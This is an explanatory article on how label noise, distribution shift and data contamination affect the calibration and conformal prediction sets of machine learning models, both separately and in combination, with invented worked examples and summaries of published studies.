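# Uncertainty estimates when noise, distribution shift and contamination occur together

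## Calibration, prediction sets and three ways data can be imperfect

Machine learning models often give an uncertainty estimate, a number or range that shows how far to trust a prediction. A weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, an image classifier assigns 92% to "cat", and a house price model gives a range from €280,000 to €320,000. People act on these estimates, as when a doctor orders a second test because a prediction is very uncertain. Checking whether the estimates are right requires data with recorded answers, but some of those answers may be wrong, the population may have changed since the data were collected, or records from another source may have been mixed in. Most tests look at one of these flaws at a time, although real data often have several at once, and their effects can hide, enlarge or reverse one another.

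Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. For example, a photograph may show so little of a building that it could be a church or a palace, and more photographs of the same kind do not reduce this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can in principle reduce it. However, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the line between the two depends on the chosen model and inputs.

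### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. For a yes-or-no question, let f(X) be the probability of "yes" that the model gives for an input X, and let Y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define perfect calibration as

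P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X).

Calibration is a weak requirement. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

When there are more than two possible answers, researchers usually look only at the model's top answer and call its probability the confidence. The simplest check is the signed gap, which is the mean confidence minus the accuracy. The model is overconfident if the gap is positive and underconfident if it is negative.

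A model can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, and the signed gap lets the two offset each other. The expected calibration error (ECE) is meant to prevent this. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give the formula as

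ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where the sum runs over the bins b, n_b is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented answers in three bins.

| Confidence range | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.010 |
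| 70–90% | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.015 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 0.95 | 0.87 | +0.08 | 0.040 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.065. The signed gap is smaller, 0.810 − 0.765 = +0.045, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the other two.

The same offsetting can happen inside a single bin, where the ECE cannot detect it. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an extreme case in which X is a random number between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" exactly when X lies in the middle half of that range. The model's output rises with X from just below 0.5 to just above it. With two bins that meet at 0.5, half the answers in each bin are "yes", so the binned error is close to zero. But each output corresponds to a single value of X, which determines the answer, so the average gap between output and answer is 0.5 without bins. Narrower bins would expose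 the problem, but each would hold fewer answers, making its accuracy a noisier estimate.

A proper score is one that a forecaster optimises on average by stating the true probabilities. The best-known example is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. In temperature scaling, the developer tries to improve a model's calibration by dividing its raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The developer picks the number that best fits a held-out set of labelled examples, called calibration data.

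### Prediction sets

Calibration data can also turn a single prediction into a range of values, or a set of labels, that contains the true answer with a chosen frequency. The general method is conformal prediction, and its most widely used version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps when the answer is a number:

1. Fit a model on one part of the data, and hold back n labelled examples for calibration.
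2. For each held-back example, compute a score, the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the true value.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For each new input, report the model's prediction plus or minus that score.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rule uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is €21,000, every house gets a range of €21,000 on either side of its predicted price. With only eight examples, the rule requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the range becomes infinite.

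For classification, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the model's probability for the correct class as the score. The prediction set then contains every class whose probability is high enough, so it may have one label for an easy photograph and several for a hard one.

Coverage is how often the range or set contains the true answer, and it is guaranteed to be at least 1−α. The proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates in a few lines, uses ranks. If every ordering of the new example's score and the n calibration scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks, so it falls among the k lowest with probability k/(n+1), ignoring ties. With 99 calibration scores and k = 90, coverage is exactly 90%. With 500 calibration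 scores, the rule picks the 451st, and coverage is 451/501, or about 90.02%.

That argument assumes that every ordering is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. Independent draws from one population satisfy it, and so do names drawn from a hat without replacement. The proof makes no assumptions about the model. If the model is terrible, the ranges will be wide, but they will still contain the truth as often as promised. However, the promised rate is an average over the whole population. A method reaches 90% coverage if it covers 95% of cases in a group that makes up four fifths of the population and only 70% of cases in the rest.

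### Label noise

Label noise means that recorded labels differ from the correct ones. The overall error rate matters, and so does what the errors depend on.

Uniform noise affects every example with the same probability. In *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala illustrates it with five classes (cat, dog, car, dock and rock), where each label is right 80% of the time and is replaced by each of the other four 5% of the time. Under class-dependent noise, the rate varies with the true class. In Gala's second illustration, annotators label 40% of docks as rocks but never mislabel a rock. Input-dependent noise varies with the individual example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) notes that a blurry X-ray receives more wrong diagnoses than a sharp one. In some theoretical models, the error rate depends on how close an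 example is to the boundary between two classes.

For two classes, theorists commonly assume that the two flip rates add up to less than one, because labels carry no information when the sum is exactly one. For example, if annotators miss 60% of real tumours and report a tumour in 40% of healthy patients, they record a tumour in 40% of both groups. If the sum exceeds one, they record tumours more often in healthy patients than in patients who have one.

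Gala describes uniform noise as the least realistic kind and generally the least harmful, but it is also the easiest kind to inject in an experiment. Noise rates in real datasets vary a lot. Gala quotes one check in which a dermatologist judged 3.4% of 504 skin photographs to be wrongly labelled, and another in which at least 24.6% of the pedestrian annotations in a driving dataset were missing or inaccurate.

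### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the population on which someone built or calibrated a model and the one on which they use it. Its standard varieties follow from two ways of splitting up the joint probability of inputs and labels, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

**A shift in inputs**, or covariate shift, changes P(X) and leaves P(Y | X) alone. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Such a shift can break calibration even though the correct answer for any given image stays the same, because calibration is an average over all the images that get the same confidence. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each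 photograph in a batch, half taken by day and half by night, and is right on 90% of the daytime photographs and 70% of the nighttime ones. The model is calibrated on the whole batch, but if it is used only at night, it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

**A shift in class frequencies** changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y). Researchers call this label shift. Unlike label noise, it can occur when every label is correct. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For example, a model calibrated at a clinic where 10% of patients have a disease might give a patient a 50% chance of having it, or odds of 1. If the model is used at a clinic where only 2% have the disease, the correct odds for that prediction are (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%.

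**A shift in the link between input and label**, or concept shift, changes P(Y | X). A hospital that treats patients earlier will see fewer deteriorate from the same starting condition, so a model trained elsewhere will overestimate their risk. P(Y | X) can also change when only the labelling differs. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes health centres that use different grading scales, or where trainees label scans at one centre and senior radiologists at another, so the same scan tends to get different labels. If one centre's labels are correct, the other centre's discrepancies are also label noise.

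In practice these varieties are hard to separate. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that estimates the chance that a US veteran will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. The mean predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of veterans with such an event fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. With the event rate in place of accuracy, the signed gap went from −0.1 to +0.7 percentage points. Comparing only the mean predictions would have missed this change. Many inputs had also shifted, including telehealth use and hospital stays. Yet when Kolla and colleagues retrained the score without the variables they had linked to the drift, its performance drifted just as much. That suggests outcomes changed for similar patients, perhaps because the pandemic kept people out of hospital.

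### Contamination and leakage

In contamination, a fraction δ of the data comes from a foreign distribution Q, and the rest from the population of interest, P₀:

P = (1−δ)P₀ + δQ.

The statistician Peter Huber introduced this model in 1964. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, describe it as a process that independently replaces each record, with probability δ, with a draw from Q. Q can be any distribution. The draws could be readings from a broken thermometer in a weather log, or cartoons in a collection of pet photographs.

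The definition of contamination includes some label noise. Suppose we keep every image in Gala's five classes but, with probability 0.25, replace its label with one drawn at random from the five. The label is still right with probability 0.75 + 0.25/5 = 0.80, and each wrong label has probability 0.05. This is the uniform noise described above, written as contamination with δ = 0.25. Contamination can also cause label errors, because if a foreign image belongs to none of the available classes and there is no "other" option, any label it gets is wrong. Under contamination, unlike distribution shift, P₀ is still the population that matters, and the foreign records are a nuisance.

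In work on language models, "contamination" often means something else: the model's training data included test questions or close copies of them. Leakage is a better word for that. Leaked items can be genuine and correctly labelled, but because the model was trained on them, its results on them are weak evidence of how it will perform on new questions. From here on, contamination means only the mixture with a foreign distribution, and leakage means only test items in the training data.

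### Four stages

Each imperfection can enter during a model's training, calibration, testing or use. The table shows one everyday example of each kind at all four stages.

| Stage | Label noise: wrong diagnoses on blurry X-rays | Distribution shift: day and night photographs | Contamination: cartoons among pet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns wrong diagnoses | The model learns from daytime images only | The model learns partly from cartoons |
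| Calibration | Wrong diagnoses influence the temperature or the size of the sets | Daytime errors determine the size of sets for night images | Errors on cartoons influence the sets for real pets |
| Testing | Some correct answers count as mistakes | A daytime test says little about the night | Cartoons distort the measured accuracy and confidence |
| Use | Wrong follow-up diagnoses mislead whoever monitors the model | The camera runs after dark | Users upload cartoons |

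Label noise differs from the other entries in the bottom row because a deployed model makes predictions before anyone has recorded a label. The noise enters later, through the outcomes people collect to monitor or recalibrate the model.

The stage at which flawed data enter can matter as much as the kind of flaw. In split conformal prediction, the coverage guarantee holds for any model, so bad training data alone cannot break it, though they usually make the prediction ranges wider. Bad calibration data can break the guarantee because they change which error sets the width of the ranges. Errors confined to the test set change only the measured coverage, not the ranges. A shift that begins after testing can break the guarantee even if every earlier measurement looked fine.

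## What it means for imperfections to interact

Testing one imperfection at a time is cheaper than testing combinations. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. Each imperfection has an effect on calibration that an experiment can measure.
2. The effects add up.

If both are true, separate tests predict the joint result. For example, if noisy training labels lower the signed gap by 5 points and a new population raises it by 8, the two together should raise it by 3.

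The first premise has good support. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, trained a classifier on small photographs in 100 classes. In half of the classes, they gave each training label a 30% chance of being replaced with a random one. The model was underconfident on those classes, with a mean confidence of 0.627 and an accuracy of 0.689. It was slightly overconfident on the other classes, with a mean confidence of 0.781 and an accuracy of 0.768.

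Shifts in the inputs tend to have the opposite effect, making models overconfident. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated clouds, sensor noise and blur to satellite images and tested 16 image models. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third of five cloud levels. Almost every model became overconfident, and more so as the corruption got worse.

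The second premise is an assumption that can fail. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, repaired three flaws in a collection of scanned documents: wrong labels, test pages with near-copies in the training data, and stamped codes that help a model guess the class. For one older image model, the separate repairs changed accuracy by +3.5, −3.5 and −0.8 points. If these effects added up, making all three repairs would lower accuracy by 0.8 points, but it raised accuracy by 0.9. The main reason was that test pages without a near-copy had more wrong labels than the others, so removing the copies lowered measured accuracy more before the labels were corrected.

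### The interaction contrast

Let e be any measure of how a model performs, such as the signed gap. The interaction contrast for two imperfections is

e(both) − e(first only) − e(second only) + e(neither).

The interaction contrast equals the effect of the first imperfection when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If the contrast is zero, the effects add. Epidemiologists use the same formula for two causes of a disease, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* applies it to two treatments. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) extends it to three features of a prompt by subtracting the baseline and all three separate effects from the joint result.

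An invented example shows how the contrast can be nonzero. Suppose 10% of a hospital's X-rays are blurry, and annotators mislabel 30% of the blurry ones but only 2% of the sharp ones. Suppose also that the correct diagnosis can be read from every image, and that a model learns the frequencies of the recorded labels perfectly. The model always picks the right diagnosis, because most labels are right, but its confidence is 98% on sharp images and 70% on blurry ones. Zhao and colleagues prove a simple version of this result for a linear classifier. In the hospital example, the mean confidence is 95.2% and the accuracy is 100%, so the signed gap is −4.8 points.

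A second hospital, where 60% of X-rays are blurry, then adopts the model. Mean confidence falls to 81.2%, so the gap is −18.8 points. A model trained on correct labels would be fully confident and always right at both hospitals, so its gap would be 0 at each. The contrast is therefore −18.8 + 4.8 − 0 + 0 = −14 points. If tested separately, the shift would show no effect and the label noise would show an effect of less than 5 points.

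In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) call this kind of dependence a gating effect, because the population determines how much disagreement between labellers counts. They measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event. In their simulation, two labellers place the boundary between two classes at different points, and two populations move together along the range of inputs. The distance between the populations stays at about 0.38, but the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels rises sharply when the populations reach the inputs on which the labellers disagree.

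Venkatesh and colleagues also prove a limit on the joint distance. If two populations are 0.4 apart and the labellers' answers differ by at most 0.5 on any input, disagreement can add at most (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3. Disagreement adds distance only where the populations overlap, because elsewhere they already differ completely. These distances help bound a model's error, but they don't determine its calibration.

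### Masking, amplification and reversal

Ecologists describe joint effects as synergistic or antagonistic. Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015), in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, point out that these terms are ambiguous when two effects oppose each other, because whatever strengthens one works against the other. They propose classifying joint effects by size and direction.

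Interacting imperfections can affect calibration in three ways. In masking, two imperfections push a measure in opposite directions, so it looks good even though both are present. In amplification, the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, as with the blurry X-rays. In reversal, one imperfection changes the direction of the other's effect. The table gives invented signed gaps for each pattern, in percentage points.

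| Pattern | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0 | −12 | +15 | +3 | 0 |
| Amplification | 0 | −5 | 0 | −19 | −14 |
| Reversal | 0 | −5 | +10 | +18 | +13 |

In the last row, the first imperfection lowers the gap by 5 points on its own but raises it by 8 when the second is present. Masking can occur without an interaction, as in the first row, where the effects add exactly and nearly cancel.

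### A two-by-two example

The masking row comes from the following invented classifier. Accuracy here means agreement with correct labels.

| Condition | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy training labels only | 0.70 | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Shift only | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.62 | +0.03 | 0.03 |

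The contrast for the signed gap is 0.03 + 0.12 − 0.15 + 0 = 0. Confidence and accuracy are additive too. But for the absolute gap, the contrast is 0.03 − 0.12 − 0.15 + 0 = −0.24. Someone who measured only the two separate absolute gaps might add them and expect a joint gap of 0.27, nine times the actual one.

With both imperfections, the model looks almost calibrated, although its accuracy has fallen by 23 points. A user who reads "65%" gets a right answer 62% of the time, so the confidence is not misleading here. But this is only because two errors happen to offset each other. If a developer raises confidence by 0.12 to correct for the effect of label noise, the mean confidence becomes 0.77 and the full gap of 0.15 returns. Retraining on correct labels also brings back the full gap, so it would look like a mistake if judged by the absolute gap alone, even though it raises accuracy from 0.62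 to 0.65.

An absolute measure can therefore show an interaction when the underlying errors have none. Noise raises the absolute gap by 0.12 on the original population and lowers it by 0.12 on the new one, so its effect reverses. In genetics, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* explains a related problem. A non-linear change of scale can turn additive effects into interactions, while an effect that changes direction does so on every scale. That rule covers only changes of scale that keep values in the same order. Taking absolute values can change the order, since −0.12 is less than +0.03 but has the larger absolute value, so it can create a reversal from purely additive errors.

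The ECE shares this weakness when the two imperfections push the same bin in opposite directions. Reporting the direction of the errors helps somewhat. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the absolute calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. In the previous section's 1,000-answer example, these parts are 0.055 and 0.010. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the signed gap. But if label noise and a shift cancel on each answer, both parts are small and the split reveals neither imperfection.

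### When effects can be expected to add

*Concurrent anthropogenic stressors affect plant–soil systems with different plant diversity levels*, a study of plants and soil, compares three rules for predicting a joint effect. The additive rule sums the separate changes, the multiplicative rule multiplies the proportional changes, and the dominant rule counts only the strongest effect. Applied to the accuracies in the two-by-two example, the rules give predictions of 62%, 62.7% and 65%, respectively.

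The example follows the additive rule exactly, so it departs slightly from the multiplicative one. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that whenever two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one varies in size with the other on at least one of the two scales. A claim that two imperfections "do not interact" is therefore incomplete without the measure and the scale.

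Adding the separate effects is a reasonable approximation when they are small and the measure changes smoothly. The interaction is then roughly proportional to the product of the two strengths. If two imperfections at full strength have an interaction of 10 points, reducing each to a tenth of its strength reduces the interaction to about 0.1 points, while the separate effects shrink only to a tenth. The absolute gap is an exception because it has a sharp corner at zero, where a calibrated model starts. Two opposite effects of one point each produce an absolute gap of one point separately but cancel when combined, so the interaction is −2 points, as large as the two separate effects added together.

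Effects can also add when the imperfections enter at different stages and change different quantities. Suppose some calibration labels and some test labels are wrong. The wrong calibration labels change the temperature, which changes confidence but not the model's top answers. The wrong test labels change the measured accuracy but not the confidence. Since the signed gap is confidence minus accuracy, the two effects add exactly.

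Imperfections can still interact when they affect different stages. Suppose wrong calibration labels produce a bad temperature, and the model is then applied to nighttime photographs instead of daytime ones. The bad temperature may change confidence by different amounts on the two kinds of image. If it does, the effects of the wrong labels and the shift on the gap don't add.

Finally, an absolute measure behaves like a signed one if the sign of the gap never changes. If a model is overconfident in all four conditions, for example, its absolute gaps equal its signed gaps and have the same contrast. For the ECE to behave this way, the sign would have to stay the same in every bin, and the answers would have to stay in their bins. Both are unlikely to hold when one imperfection lowers confidence and another lowers accuracy.

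### Calibrated against which target?

The four rows of the two-by-two table come from only two models, one trained on correct labels and one on noisy labels. The second model's calibration depends on the population it is tested on. It is underconfident by 12 points on the old population and overconfident by 3 on the new one.

The choice of labels matters just as much. Suppose seven of ten annotators call the building in a photograph a church and three call it a palace. A model calibrated to the majority vote should give "church" 100%, because that vote is always "church", while one calibrated to the answer of a randomly chosen annotator should give it 70%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) defines calibration separately for each of these targets.

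The better number depends on why the annotators disagreed. 70% may be a fair description if the photograph is ambiguous, but it is too low if the building is clearly a church and three people clicked the wrong button. The votes are the same in both cases. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that adjusting a model to agree with its annotators can make its calibration against the true labels worse.

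Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how far apart two such targets can be, using photographs with about 51 annotations each and pairs of sentences with 100 each. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full distribution of human answers. The second temperature was 1.26 to 3.48 times the first across all nine combinations of model and dataset, so it gave lower confidence in every case.

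For DistilBERT, a small language model, the two targets conflicted on one set of sentence pairs. The higher temperature improved the Brier score against the human answers from 0.184 to 0.140, but it raised the ECE against the majority label from 0.091 to 0.130. It improved both measures in the other five combinations of language model and dataset, so a single adjustment can sometimes improve results on both targets.

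*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that a model developed at a specialist hospital may give invalid risk estimates for typical patients at a regional one. Improving calibration for one population can harm it for another. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) combined two training methods that discourage high confidence. Without later recalibration, the combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of eight tasks, but it often worsened calibration on the original population. The lower confidence probably offset some of the overconfidence caused by the shift, which would be a deliberate form of masking.

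With contamination, one must also choose whether to measure calibration on the clean data or on the mixture. Suppose a pet classifier gives 90% confidence to every image, and is right on 90% of real pets and 40% of cartoons. If a tenth of the images are cartoons, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%. The model is calibrated on pets but overconfident by 5 percentage points on the mixture. The result on pets is the relevant one if the cartoons got into the test set by accident, while the result on the mixture is relevant if users upload cartoons.

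### Testing at the place of use

A hospital with its own labelled X-rays might see no need for any of this, because it could test the model on them. Those X-rays already reflect whatever imperfections are present, in the right combination, so no one would have to assume that their effects add.

This objection is right if the local data are correctly labelled and stay representative of the cases the model will see. Both conditions are hard to meet, because local labels can contain the same kinds of mistakes as any others and a local population can change. In the two-by-two example, a test on the new population shows a gap of only 3 points, but if the old population returns, the same model is underconfident by 12 points. *Calibration*, an article on clinical prediction models, recommends continued monitoring in local settings for this reason.

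The meaning of "local" can also be unclear. *Against reflexive recalibration* observes that there is no agreement on whether to adjust a medical model for a continent, a country or a region. Patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris.

Even a perfect local test measures only the joint result of the imperfections, so a developer cannot tell from it which repair would help more. In the example, the test would give a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.62. Correcting the training labels would raise accuracy by 3 points, while undoing the effect of the shift would raise it by 20.

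Several methods try to divide a change in performance among its causes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the effect of new inputs from the effect of a changed relationship between inputs and labels, since the two need different solutions. *TRACE* (2026) examines how errors on the original population change when a developer replaces a model, and pairs each cause with a response. For example, it pairs a sign of overfitting with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data.

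*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, which average a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could appear. With two causes, the Shapley value of each is the average of its effect alone and its effect when the other is already present.

These methods still depend on the choice of measure. For the signed gap in the two-by-two example, the Shapley values are −0.12 for noise and +0.15 for the shift. For the absolute gap, noise adds 0.12 when it comes first and removes 0.12 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero and the shift's is 0.03. A developer who used the absolute gap would conclude that the noisy labels had no effect on calibration.

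## Measuring calibration with wrong labels

In the two-by-two example, accuracy meant agreement with correct labels. Few developers can measure that, because the people or programs that mislabel training data often label the calibration and test data too.

### Wrong labels in the training data

The best-known result is from 2020, when Zhao and colleagues ran a companion to the half-noisy experiment described earlier. They used the same collection of small photographs, CIFAR-100, and gave every training label a 30% chance of corruption. A network trained on these labels was underconfident on the test images, whereas one trained on the original labels was overconfident.

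Zhao and colleagues traced the underconfidence to when training stopped. Once a network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, it can still lower its training loss by scaling up its raw scores, which pushes its confidence towards 100%. Their network trained on noisy labels never reached that stage. Its validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), compared with epoch 172 for the network trained on clean labels.

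A later paper, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), trained simple networks on data with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. After five epochs, the networks still predicted the correct label for most of the mislabelled examples, from 96% at the lowest noise rate to 83% at the highest. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 they reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Developers may have little reason to stop training before networks memorise wrong labels. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) hypothesises that large, competitive image classifiers gain nothing from early stopping, even with extensive label noise.

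Direct evidence is mixed on whether memorising wrong labels makes models overconfident on new data. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that wrong labels worsen overfitting and lead to overconfidence in adversarial training, where a network learns from deliberately disturbed images. But in *ProSelfLC* (2022), networks fully trained on CIFAR-100 with noisy labels were overconfident only on the mislabelled training images. They were underconfident on the correctly labelled ones and only slightly miscalibrated on test images.

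Underconfidence still appears in recent models after short training on partly wrong labels. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a language model for four epochs to choose among options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. With uncorrupted labels, the model was overconfident by 6.6 percentage points. With 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels replaced at random, it was underconfident by 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points.

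At 10% noise, accuracy fell by 0.2 points and the ECE stayed close to its clean value of about 7%. A developer who tracked only those two numbers would have missed an 11-point swing from overconfidence to underconfidence. Some of the swing may come from the calibration step, because Khan and Misri's calibration labels had the same noise as the training labels.

The training loss also affects how label noise changes calibration. In *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026), raising the noise rate from 0 to 20% increased the ECE from 0.28 to 0.37 with one noise-resistant loss and lowered it from 0.29 to 0.24 with another. At 20% noise, the model trained with the first loss was both the most accurate and the worst calibrated. A third run had an ECE of 0.0001 because the model had learned almost nothing and gave nearly equal probability to every sign.

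### Wrong labels in the test data

The bias from wrong test labels follows from a short calculation. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability a, and each test label is wrong with probability ε, regardless of whether the model is right. The model agrees with the recorded label in two cases:

- The model and the label are both right, with probability a(1−ε).
- The model and the label are both wrong, with probability (1−a)ε.

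The observed accuracy is the sum, a + ε(1−2a). The model's confidence does not depend on the test labels, so

observed gap = true gap + ε(2a−1).

The table applies this to a model that always gives 95% confidence, with 10% of the test labels wrong. A distribution shift then lowers the model's true accuracy from 95% to 60%.

| | True accuracy | Observed accuracy | True gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
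| Before the shift | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | +0.09 |
| After the shift | 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.35 | +0.37 |
| Change | −0.35 | −0.28 | +0.35 | +0.28 |

Both observed gaps are larger than the true ones, but the increase between them is too small. The shift adds 0.35 to the true gap and only 0.28 to the observed one, because label noise multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1−2ε, which is 0.8 here. The interaction contrast is 0.37 − 0.09 − 0.35 + 0 = −0.07. This interaction comes entirely from the measurement, so someone who subtracts the gap observed before the shift as a baseline will underestimate the shift's effect by a fifth.

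For a model that is right more than half the time, the bias is positive, so a calibrated model looks overconfident. An underconfident model can look calibrated. For example, if its confidence is 0.86 and its true accuracy is 0.95, the observed gap is zero. Collecting more labels of the same quality makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. With more classes, the shrinkage is milder if the errors are spread evenly. For 100 classes and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 0.90. Wrong answer keys bias tests of language models in the same way.

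The calculation assumes that a label is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model is right. In practice, wrong labels are often on difficult cases. When Khan and Misri had an independent model relabel their test items, its labels differed from the originals on 3.5% of them. Their own model made errors on 39.9% of those items and on 12.2% of the rest.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to relabel images of digits and found a similar pattern. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, models scored about 3 percentage points higher against the new labels than against the old ones where the annotators disagreed, and the scores were identical on the other images.

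This dependence can change the size of the bias and even its direction. In the shifted population above, with a true accuracy of 0.60, suppose all the wrong labels fall on cases that the model gets right. The observed accuracy is then 0.50. If they all fall on cases that the model gets wrong, and the annotators make the same mistakes as the model, it is 0.70. The observed gap can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.45, all with 10% of the labels wrong. Blurry images create a real risk of the smaller gap, because they can mislead a model and an annotator in the same way.

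### Wrong labels in the calibration data

When a developer fits a temperature on data with wrong labels, the same error in measured accuracy carries over into the model's confidence. If the model in the table is right 95% of the time and 10% of the calibration labels are wrong, the best-fitting temperature lowers its confidence to about 86%, which makes it underconfident by 9 points.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, tested how wrong labels affect temperature scaling on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and images of colon tissue. The fitted temperature rose roughly in a straight line as the noise rate increased from 0 to 40%. With 20% of the calibration labels wrong, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no adjustment in eight of nine combinations of dataset and network. Wrong labels did much less harm in training. With a noise-resistant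 training method and 20% wrong labels, accuracy on the skin lesions fell only from 90.9% to 89.8%.

An ordinary test may not reveal the problem if its labels have the same noise as the calibration labels. The observed accuracy is then also 0.86, so the observed gap is zero while the true gap is −0.09. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* found this pattern with human annotators, using photographs with three extra labels each, reduced to animal or vehicle. Recalibrating a model to the average of the three labels cut the ECE against those labels from 2.8% to 0.45% but worsened it against the dataset's original labels.

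Distribution shift can also mask the error caused by wrong calibration labels. If accuracy falls to 0.60 and confidence stays at 0.86, the true gap is 0.26. Correct calibration labels would have led to a gap of 0.35, so the wrong labels appear to help.

### Correcting the accuracy in each bin

If the noise rate is known, the formula for observed accuracy can be run backwards. Penso does this with a measure called Noisy-adaECE, first published with Lior Frenkel and Jacob Goldberger in 2024. For k classes and evenly spread errors, it takes four steps:

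1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the share of recorded labels that agree with the model, Ã.
3. Estimate the true accuracy as (Ã − ε/(k−1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(k−1)), and move any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.
4. Average the absolute gaps between estimated accuracy and mean confidence, and choose the temperature that makes this average smallest.

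In the two-class example, step 3 turns 0.86 back into 0.95 and 0.58 back into 0.60, which recovers the full effect of the shift. The method needs only the average error in each bin, so there is no need to identify which labels are wrong. However, it also magnifies chance fluctuations in the observed accuracy, by a factor of five when there are two classes and 40% of the labels are wrong.

The next table gives Penso's calibration error results, in percent, for one common image network on correctly labelled test images. The noise rate was 20%, and the method was given the true rate as an input.

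| Dataset | No calibration | Temperature from correct labels | Temperature from noisy labels | Temperature from corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.59 | 1.63 | 11.81 | 1.52 |
| Skin lesions | 3.51 | 1.98 | 18.75 | 3.04 |
| Colon tissue | 11.50 | 2.23 | 13.00 | 2.42 |

Developers rarely know the true noise rate. In a second experiment, Penso also corrupted the training labels and estimated a noise matrix during training, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. More than 60% of the chest X-rays showed no disease, and with such unbalanced classes the estimate was poor. At 5% noise, the calibration error was 12.8% with the estimated matrix, 5.9% with no correction and 4.3% with the true matrix. After Penso removed the X-rays without disease, the calibration error was slightly lower with the estimated matrix (5.3%) than with no correction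 (5.9%).

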